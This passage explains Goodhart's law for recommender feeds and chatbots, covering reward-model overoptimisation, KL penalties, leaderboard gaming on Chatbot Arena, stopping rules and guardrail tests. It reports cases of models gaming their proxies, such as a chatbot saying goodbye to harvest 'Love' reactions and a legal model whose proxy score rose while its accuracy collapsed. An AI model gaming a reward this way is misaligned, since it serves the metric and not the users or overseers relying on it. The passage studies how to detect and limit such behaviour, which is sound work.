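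A proxy can become more reliable at the top of its range if the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. Very valuable options are then more common than very large discrepancies, so most of the highest scores reflect real value. This could happen in a catalogue with a few titles that people love. The overall correlation between the proxy and the goal doesn't show which tail is heavier.

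### When errors depend on quality

These results assume that the discrepancy is unrelated to an option's value. That is doubtful for thumbnails, since a poor video has more to gain from a misleading one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For normal distributions in which the goal varies more than the discrepancy, they find that at high cut-offs:

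expected *G* ≈ cut-off × (variance of *G* + *C*) / (variance of *G* + variance of *D* + 2*C*)

Here *C* is the covariance between goal and discrepancy. When *C* is zero, the fraction is again the squared correlation. If the variances of *G* and *D* are 2 and 1, each point of the cut-off adds 0.67 points of value when *C* is 0. It adds 0.63 when *C* is 0.5, because the proxy then tends to exaggerate good options, and 0.75 when *C* is −0.5. In all three cases, the correlation among the top options weakens as the cut-off rises, but their value keeps increasing. The paper calls this *benign* Goodhart.

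Dependence can do much more harm when the tail is heavy. In another of the paper's examples, the least valuable options have the largest discrepancies, and selecting on the proxy pushes the expected value towards zero, the lowest possible. Doubling a high cut-off divides the expected value by about 6 if the tail of the discrepancies falls off as *x*^(−3.5), and by 16 if the tail is lighter and falls off as *x*^(−5). A lighter tail therefore isn't always safer, but this is one constructed example and doesn't show how common such cases are.

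El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has shown them. The proxy underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, proxy and goal scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal. The highest goal score among the candidates was 56,539.

### Inspecting the tail

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can predict the point at which optimising a general-purpose AI system starts to do harm. A feed operator has an easier task because it can measure what happens to real posts at each level of the proxy.

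To estimate how much of a measured gain is noise, the operator needs a measure of the goal, such as survey answers, for a sample of posts. A random sample of 1,000 posts will contain only about one from the top 0.1 per cent, so the sample should include many extra posts from that group. Each post also needs answers from many users, because with only a few, noise in the survey can look like a gap between the proxy and the goal.

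The operator then compares the average value of the top 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent of posts by proxy score. If the average keeps rising as the group narrows, stricter selection is still helping users. If it levels off, stricter selection no longer helps, and if it falls, the system is already selecting too narrowly.

Once proxy and goal are on the same scale, the operator can also check whether the discrepancies between them have a heavy tail. For each of several cut-offs, the operator calculates the average excess of the discrepancies above it. This average shrinks as the cut-off rises if the discrepancies are normal, stays the same if they are exponential and grows in proportion to the cut-off if they follow a power law. For the power law in the table above, it would be 0.67 at a cut-off of 1, 1.33 at 2 and 2.67 at 4. Chatbot developers have reason to make the same check, because heavy tails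 can make KL penalties, which are meant to keep a tuned model close to its starting point, ineffective.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and could then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The model it then made public ranked second, according to the paper's conference version.

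Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To measure the effect of repeated attempts, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the advantage of private testing, but the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

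In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the size of the effect. It said that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and that its own analysis showed a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also said that the identical entries had overlapping confidence intervals and that any bias would disappear as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not separate noise from real differences between variants, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

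The operators were right to separate noise from real differences, but the noise could still matter. The identical entries had intervals of roughly ±21 points. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. The operators' figure of 11 points implies intervals about half as wide. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many votes each variant receives before a company chooses one.

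The operators have since adopted a version of re-running the winner. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 they have marked the score of any model tested anonymously before its release as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. In July 2025 they also changed their scoring method, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, still lets companies test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time, and to publish every score.

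New votes can't correct a lasting gap between what voters like and what makes a model useful. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its ranked Llama 4 model was a version customised for human preference. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that answers to ArenaHard's 500 prompts are scored by an AI judge rather than human voters, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard.

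## Deciding how far to optimise

Operators choose how hard a system optimises its proxy, even if only by accepting a default setting. A feed's engineers decide how many candidates compete for each place, and a chatbot's developers decide when to stop training. Most measurements of how quality changes with optimisation come from chatbots, because researchers can easily generate thousands of answers to the same question. A few recent measurements come from an online shop and a live product.

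### Measuring how far a system has moved

Tuning makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, expresses the total change as one number:

KL = sum over all outputs of *P* × log(*P*/*Q*)

Here *Q* is the probability that the original system produces an output, *P* is the probability that the tuned system does, and the logarithm is natural. KL is the average, over the tuned system's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which tuning multiplied each output's probability. An unchanged system has a KL of zero. Suppose a recommender showed a user comedy and news equally often, and after tuning it shows comedy 90 per cent of the time. Comedy is now 1.8 times as likely and news 0.2 times as likely, so KL is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.37.

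The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which the system generates *n* answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. *Reinforcement learning* instead changes the model in many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more common.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how quality changes with KL. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they tuned a language model to score well with a proxy and checked its answers with the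 gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

A higher *α* means faster early gains, and a higher *β* means those gains turn into losses sooner. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

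If a chatbot uses best-of-n with *α* = 1.2 and *β* = 0.4, its gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) = 1.5. At that point, KL is 2.25 and the chatbot compares about 25 answers.

| Answers compared | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 0.00 |

Going from 25 answers to 1,000 takes 40 times the computing power and loses almost two fifths of the gain, leaving a worse result than picking the best of three answers. Stopping at 10 loses only about 4 per cent of the gain because the curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a team that isn't sure where the peak lies loses little by stopping slightly early.

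Larger proxy models had a lower *β* and a higher peak. More data also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that suits one method can't be used for the other.

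### Replications on newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data helped less than the one before. Their theory implies that a team should raise its KL limit in line with the logarithm of the data. With the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The judge was again a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a model to write new ones.

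The curve also appears with other methods. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality also falls at high KL when developers train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality has at most one peak as optimisation increases, so a team using them that has clearly passed a peak has no reason to search for a better one further on.

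One way to optimise less is to pick a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds, rather than always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robots choosing among 75 candidate actions. The method helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

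### An online shop and a live chatbot

*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning a model that generates product recommendations at the Chinese retailer JD.com. The proxy was the click prediction of a ranking model already in use. Training on this proxy alone raised the average predicted-click score of the top ten recommendations from 0.198 to 0.216. But the share of cases in which the top ten included the customer's actual next item fell from 11.01 to 10.39 per cent, and the rate of hallucinated products rose from 0.08 to 0.89 per cent.

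The team then used the proxy only where the recommender was unsure and the ranking model could clearly tell the right product from irrelevant ones. Otherwise, the recommender learned from what customers had done. The hit rate reached 12.18 per cent partway through training and fell to 11.63 per cent by the end, so even the improved method benefited from stopping early. In a live test, the improved method raised click-through rate and viewing time by about a quarter of a per cent each. A fixed mix of the two kinds of training, tested earlier, had raised the proxy score but produced no significant change in either measure.

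Meta compared three strengths of optimisation on users of its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users give to about one message in a thousand. They gave this reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed.

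| Weight on Love | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often react at the end of a pleasant chat. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even when the user wasn't leaving. The 9.7 per cent gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. The helpfulness scores came from another reward model rather than from users. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited overoptimisation. They also penalised KL divergence throughout, but this did not prevent the goodbyes.

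### Penalising distance from the starting point

A KL penalty changes what the system maximises:

objective = proxy score − *λ* × KL

A larger *λ* keeps the tuned system closer to the original. The reasoning is that the proxy is most reliable on outputs like those in its training data, so staying close should reduce the proxy's errors.

In the OpenAI experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. Training settled at a lower KL, but the gold score at any given KL was no better than without a penalty. The researchers warned that this could depend on their training settings. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed stable, but the amount of KL a model could safely use varied with its size, so a developer can't copy a limit from one model to another.

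Accuracy can also fall while KL is still low. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model being trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. KL was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

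Teams working on push notifications have made different choices about how far to optimise. *HGenPush* (2026) leaves out the KL penalty and relies on continued training on real user behaviour to keep the model stable. *PushGen* (2025) postpones reinforcement learning because tuning for clicks could lead the model to invent celebrity names and specific numbers, which attract clicks. It uses a reward model only to choose among finished drafts.

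### When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A system can then reach any average proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the original system, while being no more useful than before.

It does this by almost always behaving as before and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. Suppose an output of the original system scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and an output of the tuned system does so with probability 10/*t*.

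| Score threshold *t* | Share of outputs above it after tuning | Gain in average proxy score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |

The gain stays at 15 while KL shrinks towards zero, because the score of the rare outputs rises as fast as their frequency falls. Replacing 10/*t* with 1,000/*t* would multiply the gain by 100, and KL would still approach zero as *t* grew. If the enormous scores come from error, users don't benefit. If the scores were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.02 could raise the average score by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2.

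The same paper also proves a favourable result: if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises usefulness without limit. The unfavourable result shows only that harmful low-KL systems exist, and training may not find them.

The researchers tested which case applies in practice on two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores for random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for text from a chatbot. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that would receive extreme scores from Starling, but found nothing that a system could exploit with a small KL divergence. Using the best result 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by only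 0.03. The tests covered only two older models and not every possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

Light tails don't guarantee safety, because the favourable result also requires the proxy's error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this. They give an example in which usefulness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores options correctly unless they are within one standard deviation of the average, in which case it adds a normally distributed error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling options with large positive errors, none of which is more than one standard deviation better than average. This kind of dependence may explain why the OpenAI team saw quality fall even though open reward models appear light-tailed.

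### Early stopping with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that does not require measuring the goal during training. They represent a system's behaviour as a point in a geometric space, based on how often the system takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the goal are directions in that space, separated by an angle *θ*.

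Tuning moves the system in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of what is possible, and from there it has to follow the edge. With each turn, a step raises the proxy by less. A step at an angle *φ* to the proxy's direction may be as much as *φ* + *θ* away from the goal's, and if that exceeds 90 degrees, the step may lower the goal. So training should stop when:

proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour < sin *θ* × the largest possible gain per unit

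If the operator believes *θ* is at most 30 degrees, training should stop once a step brings less than half the largest possible gain. If the belief is correct, optimisation up to that point can't have pushed the goal past its peak.

The rule prevented every such fall in simulations of small artificial worlds, such as an agent crossing a grid. But using it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the achievable reward on average, depending on the type of world. Without the rule, the goal fell after an initial rise in only 19.3 per cent of the experiments, so there was usually no fall to prevent. The guarantee no longer holds if *θ* is larger than the operator assumed. Karwowski and colleagues note that a team able to evaluate the goal directly could estimate *θ*, but such a team could also track the goal itself during training.

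### A practical stopping rule

The team first needs a measure of quality that the system isn't optimising and that doesn't share the proxy's errors. For a chatbot, people can compare answers from the tuned and original versions without knowing which is which. For a feed, the measure can be survey responses about a random sample of the posts shown. A second reward model trained on the same labels is a poor choice because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

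Checks should be most frequent at the start, since the legal model lost a third of its accuracy within the first tenth of training. A reasonable schedule is to save and test a version after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 100 per cent of the planned run. With best-of-n, the team can rate one large pool of answers and use those ratings to calculate the expected quality for every smaller *n*. Each check needs enough ratings to detect a change. At around 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error is more than 5 percentage points with 84 questions and 1 point with 2,500.

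| Proxy | Independent measure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Continue |
| Rising | Flat for two checks in a row | Stop and return to an earlier version |
| Rising | Falling by more than the noise | Stop immediately and read the outputs that gained most on the proxy |
| Flat | Flat | Stop, because more training only adds cost |

The team should return to the earliest version whose result is within one standard error of the best. This provides some of the safety margin that Maier and colleagues recommend, and it should lower the result only slightly where the curve is nearly flat. The best of eight results will also tend to be too high because of the optimiser's curse, so the team should test the chosen version on new questions before launching it.

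For further gains, the team can collect new ratings of the tuned system's outputs, retrain the proxy on them and start another round. Under the OpenAI formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* such rounds adds *βd* log *k* to the final gold score. This gain is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round.

A feed that retrains continuously has no final version to choose, so its operator can instead test several weights at the same time on random groups of users, as Meta did, and keep the highest weight at which the independent measure hasn't fallen. The operator needs to repeat the comparison whenever the model or the pool of candidates changes, because either change can shift the weight at which that measure peaks.

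## Constraining what the metric leaves out

Stopping early protects everything the proxy omits, but it also gives up some of the gain. A constraint can protect one quality while the system continues optimising, but it may be weak because it has a loophole or is too loose. Suppose a feed must cover at least five topics in every twenty posts. Five kinds of celebrity gossip will satisfy the rule if the software that labels topics gives each a different label. If the feed already covers eight topics, it can lose three before the rule has any effect.

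### A model of what a proxy sacrifices

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that optimises only part of what its operator wants. The operator's utility rises with each of several attributes, but the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so once that resource is fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another.

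In their example, a feed's designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with the attributes in the order first listed.

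| Ad revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the resource, enough to raise ad revenue from 1 to 3.7. Between the last two rows, cutting diversity from 1 to 0 frees one unit, which raises ad revenue from 7 to 7.07. This last cut raises the proxy by 1 per cent and lowers utility by 12 per cent.

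Setting minimum values for diversity and well-being limits how far optimisation can reduce them. With both minimums set at 4, diversity and well-being use 32 of the 100 units, and the feed ends at (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4).

| Floor under diversity and well-being | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 16.0 |

The designers don't need to know that 5 is the best level, since any floor from 4 to 6 keeps utility within about half a point of the best result. Leaving one attribute without a floor reduces utility more. If only diversity has a floor, set at 4, well-being still falls to zero and utility ends at 17.0.

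### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 covers any proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with every attribute it includes. If optimisation settles at a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The result may still be tolerable if those minimum values are acceptable.

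Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited harm. For every utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy is guaranteed to eventually push utility below any chosen level. The guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy if the condition on states does not hold.

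The loss in the feed example is limited because the system stops lowering well-being at zero. Going further would free none of the resource, since a well-being of −3 uses 9 units, just as 3 does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but their model requires resource use to rise with every attribute, and a sum of squares does not do that when an attribute is below zero.

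Utility can fall without limit only if pushing an attribute further below zero keeps freeing resources. Suppose two attributes, one named and one omitted, share 4 units. An attribute at level *s* uses *s* + *s*² units when *s* is positive and *s* units when it is negative, so a negative level frees units. Utility is again the sum of the two levels, and its maximum is 2, when both are at 1. Raising the named attribute to 3 takes 12 units and pushes the other to −8, for a utility of −5. Raising it to 10 pushes the other to −106 and utility to −96.

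Whether a feed resembles the first case or the second depends on whether active harm increases engagement. If harassment draws more comments than indifference does, well-being will fall below zero. Attention is finite, so well-being presumably has a floor, but that floor could be far below the one in the example.

### Freezing attributes or updating the proxy

The paper offers two remedies. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in a correctly weighted proxy is a gain in utility. But this doesn't guarantee that a gain is possible. In the feed example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 each takes 98 of the 100 units, so ad revenue and engagement quality stay at 1 each and utility stays at 16.

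The other remedy is to change the proxy regularly. At each review, the operator calculates each attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained per extra unit of resource put into it. When the resource an attribute uses equals the square of its value, its sensitivity is 1 divided by twice that value. At the start, sensitivity is 1/2 for ad revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so the proxy should include ad revenue and engagement quality. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 1/10 and optimisation should stop. If the system overshoots this point, diversity and well-being have the highest sensitivities and should replace the other two in the proxy.

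Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly reviewing the proxy raises utility if the system changes slowly between reviews and reduces omitted attributes only when doing so improves the proxy. Without the second condition, a system could destroy much diversity for very little revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

Combining the remedies works best. In each round, the system trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive and holds the rest fixed. Trading ad revenue against diversity gives the state (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. Trading engagement quality against well-being then raises utility to 20. If each attribute adds less utility and becomes harder to increase as it grows, the method always converges on the best state.

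Both remedies require knowledge that platforms lack. An operator can't freeze well-being without measuring it, or calculate sensitivities without knowing how much each attribute is currently worth. Reviews may also come too late, because a feed can be retrained on yesterday's clicks while the effect on retention takes months to appear. The model also has a single operator with one utility function, whereas advertisers, users and the company would weigh ad revenue and well-being differently.

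Other failures of the assumptions improve the outlook. The four attributes trade off against each other only once a system has used up its resource, so a feed with a poor model may be able to improve all of them at once. Real systems also stop optimising before the limit. The theorems therefore don't show that a given feed has passed its peak, but they give reason to look first at whatever the proxy omits.

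### Penalties, floors and guardrails

An operator can start by listing what users, creators and staff would complain about losing, then cross out anything whose loss would quickly lower the proxy. For each remaining item, the choice of limit depends on where the operator can measure it and whether any gain could make up for its loss.

A *penalty* subtracts points from the score in proportion to some harm. Unlike a KL penalty, which limits how far the whole system moves, it protects one quality. A large enough gain will still outweigh it. If a post loses 5 points for an unverified health claim, one that would otherwise score 20 still ranks above an accurate post with 14. But the penalty's weight needn't be exact. If the designers in the feed example add diversity and well-being to the proxy at half their true weight, the feed ends at (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19.0.

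A *hard floor* is a minimum that the system must meet however much engagement it loses. It suits harms that no engagement can justify, including those the law forbids, but the operator must trust the measurement behind the floor. Floors can be wasteful if they apply to every decision. In their work on fairness to users and creators, De Pasquale and colleagues prefer a penalty that the system balances over time to a hard constraint on each decision. A compromise is to apply the floor over a longer period. A feed that must give new creators one place in every list of ten will sometimes have to show a weak post, but one that must give them 10 per cent of a week's places can wait for good posts.

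A *guardrail metric* is a second measure that must stay within a set limit, however much the proxy improves. It suits qualities that show up only across many users, and teams usually check it in the A/B test before a launch. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, a paper by Netflix researchers, gives app crashes and contacts with customer service as examples.

| Omitted quality | Where the operator can measure it | Suitable limit |
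|---|---|---|
| Variety of topics | Each list of posts | Penalty for repetition |
| Absence of illegal goods | Each post | Hard floor: never recommend them |
| Exposure for new creators | All posts in a week | Floor over the week |
| App stability | Each user, within hours | Guardrail |
| Satisfaction | Survey of a sample of users | Guardrail with a large test |

### How an underpowered test passes a harmful launch

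Many companies approve a launch if the guardrail shows no statistically significant drop. *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta (Alcain, Kang et al., 2026), points out that this rule is easiest to pass when data is scarce. A small test has a wide confidence interval, which will probably include zero whatever the change does.

In a feed where half of all users return after 30 days, a change might truly lower this share by 0.5 percentage points. With 20,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 points. Only a measured drop of more than 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 points counts as significant, so the change would pass the test 83 per cent of the time. On a service with 10 million users, 50,000 fewer would then return after 30 days.

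A *non-inferiority test* reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the team to show that a change doesn't cause too much harm. The team sets a margin, the largest loss it will accept, and launches only if the data rules out a larger loss. With a margin of 0.3 points and a 5 per cent significance level, the measured effect must exceed −0.3 by at least 1.645 standard errors.

| Users per group | Harmful change passes "no significant drop" | Harmful change passes non-inferiority | Harmless change passes non-inferiority |
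|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 83% | 2% | 15% |
| 500,000 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 91% |

With a small sample, the test now blocks any change that hasn't been shown to be safe, including most harmless ones. According to Alcain and colleagues, non-inferiority tests need samples so hard to obtain that teams often go back to the flawed rule.

Adding guardrails makes a harmless change more likely to be blocked. Spotify's decision rule, described in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024), allows a launch only if at least one target metric improves significantly, every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test, no metric gets significantly worse, and the checks on the experiment itself pass. If a harmless change has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about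 11 per cent.

To keep the chance of wrongly rejecting a good change at 20 per cent, Schultzberg and colleagues divide that 20 per cent equally among the ten guardrails and the target. Each test then needs 98.2 per cent power, which takes about 2.3 times as many users as a test with 80 per cent power. The deterioration and quality checks further increase the number of users needed. It is therefore better to have only as many guardrails as can be tested adequately.

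Airbnb's system checks precision directly. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), it sends a change to review if a metric falls by more than a threshold *t*, or if the standard error isn't below a set fraction of *t*, such as 0.8. For very sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant drop triggers a review, however small. A standard error of 0.8*t* is still fairly loose, because a change that truly lowers a metric by 2*t* would show a measured drop of less than *t* about 11 per cent of the time.

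Alcain and colleagues propose to replace pass or fail with an expected loss:

expected loss = *s* × *φ*(*m*/*s*) − *m* × *Φ*(−*m*/*s*)

Here *m* is the measured effect, *s* is its standard error, and *φ* and *Φ* are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The formula averages over possible true effects, counting losses at full size and gains as zero. If the measured effect is exactly zero, the expected loss is 0.20 points with 20,000 users per group and 0.04 with 500,000, so a noisier measurement counts more heavily against a launch.

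The Meta team blocks a launch if its expected loss is above one threshold and reviews it if the loss is above a lower one. On 17 past experiments, a blocking threshold of 1 per cent matched every decision by an expert committee, which had approved 14 launches and stopped 3. When the researchers left out each experiment in turn and set the threshold using the other 16, the rule blocked two of the three launches the committee had stopped. A simpler rule based on the probability of harm did just as well because the experiments were about equally precise, so the evidence that expected loss works better is still mostly theoretical.

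An operator can also check whether its guardrails are worth having by replaying past experiments with and without them. The Netflix researchers replayed past experiments to compare proxies, and estimated that their new rule would raise the total gain in the long-term metric by 33 per cent.

### Small losses that add up

A guardrail can work perfectly on each launch and still let small losses add up to a large one. Suppose a team tests 50 changes in a year, each of which lowers the 30-day return rate by 0.1 points, well within the guardrail's margin of 0.3 points. With 500,000 users per group, each change has a 64 per cent chance of passing. About 32 launch, and together they lower the return rate from 50 to 46.8 per cent.

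In medical research, small losses can accumulate unnoticed if each new drug has only to be nearly as good as the last. Researchers call this *bio-creep*. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent less effective than the original standard. *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing margins for migraine drugs partly on the reference drug's original trials against placebo, rather than only on its latest comparison.

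The equivalent for a feed is to compare the current version with a holdout group that still has last January's version. A holdout of 20,000 users, compared with an equal number of other users, is far too small to detect a loss of 0.1 points but large enough to detect a loss of 3.2 points, which would be more than six standard errors.

Retries also cause losses. A harmful change that has a 2 per cent chance of passing one small non-inferiority test has a 19 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. Alcain and colleagues call this the "safe" winner's curse and propose countering it with the shrinkage method that Mudd and colleagues developed at Meta.

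Operators can cap the total loss with a method from reliability engineering. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a Google template in which a service that promises 99.9 per cent availability may fail on 1,000 of every million requests over four weeks. If the service exceeds this budget, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service meets its target again. A feed could have a yearly budget of, say, a 1-point loss in return rate, measured against the holdout. In the example above, the team would have used up this budget after about ten launches and would have had to recover some of the loss before launching more.

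### Who may waive a guardrail

Some launches deserve an exception, such as a security fix that slows the app. The team that wants to launch shouldn't grant its own exception, because it gets the credit for the gain while others bear the loss. At Airbnb, when an experiment fails a check, the decision goes to the affected teams and other stakeholders. InfoQ reports that the system flagged about 25 experiments a month, of which about five were eventually stopped. Alcain and colleagues suggest that a central board set the thresholds, and in Thurgood's template, disputes go to the chief technology officer.

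Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, uses AI agents to propose, code and test changes to its recommender. According to *AgentX* (2026), severe harm to a guardrail metric blocks a launch, while moderate harm sends it to human review, where a large enough gain can justify an exception. The system also combines several business objectives into one score, so a drop in one guardrail doesn't necessarily block a launch. This reduces false alarms, but it also lets other gains offset harm to a guardrail, and the combined score is itself a proxy, so any quality that must not be traded away needs a separate limit.

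The margin has to be set before the test. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, warns that people who see the results first will explain away every drop. Spotify's platform automatically applies company-wide and feature-specific guardrails to every experiment. The 42 per cent doesn't cleanly measure how much these guardrails catch, because Rydberg first attributes all the rollbacks to them but later includes changes that merely failed to improve their target.

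Someone other than the launching team should also approve the margin, because a generous one has the same effect as a waiver without being documented as one. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* counts a neutral experiment as informative only if it has enough power on every metric, and warns that teams could improve their record by declaring that only larger effects matter.

For an exception to the 30-day return guardrail, the record might look like this:

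| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit agreed before the test | Loss of at most 0.3 points |
| Result | −0.4 points, 95% interval −0.6 to −0.2 |
| Earlier attempts | Two, both failed |
| Reason | Closes a security hole; slower login explains the drop |
| Approved by | Head of retention, who is not on the launching team |
| Charged to the yearly budget | 0.4 of 1.0 points |
| Expires | After 90 days, unless a new test meets the limit |

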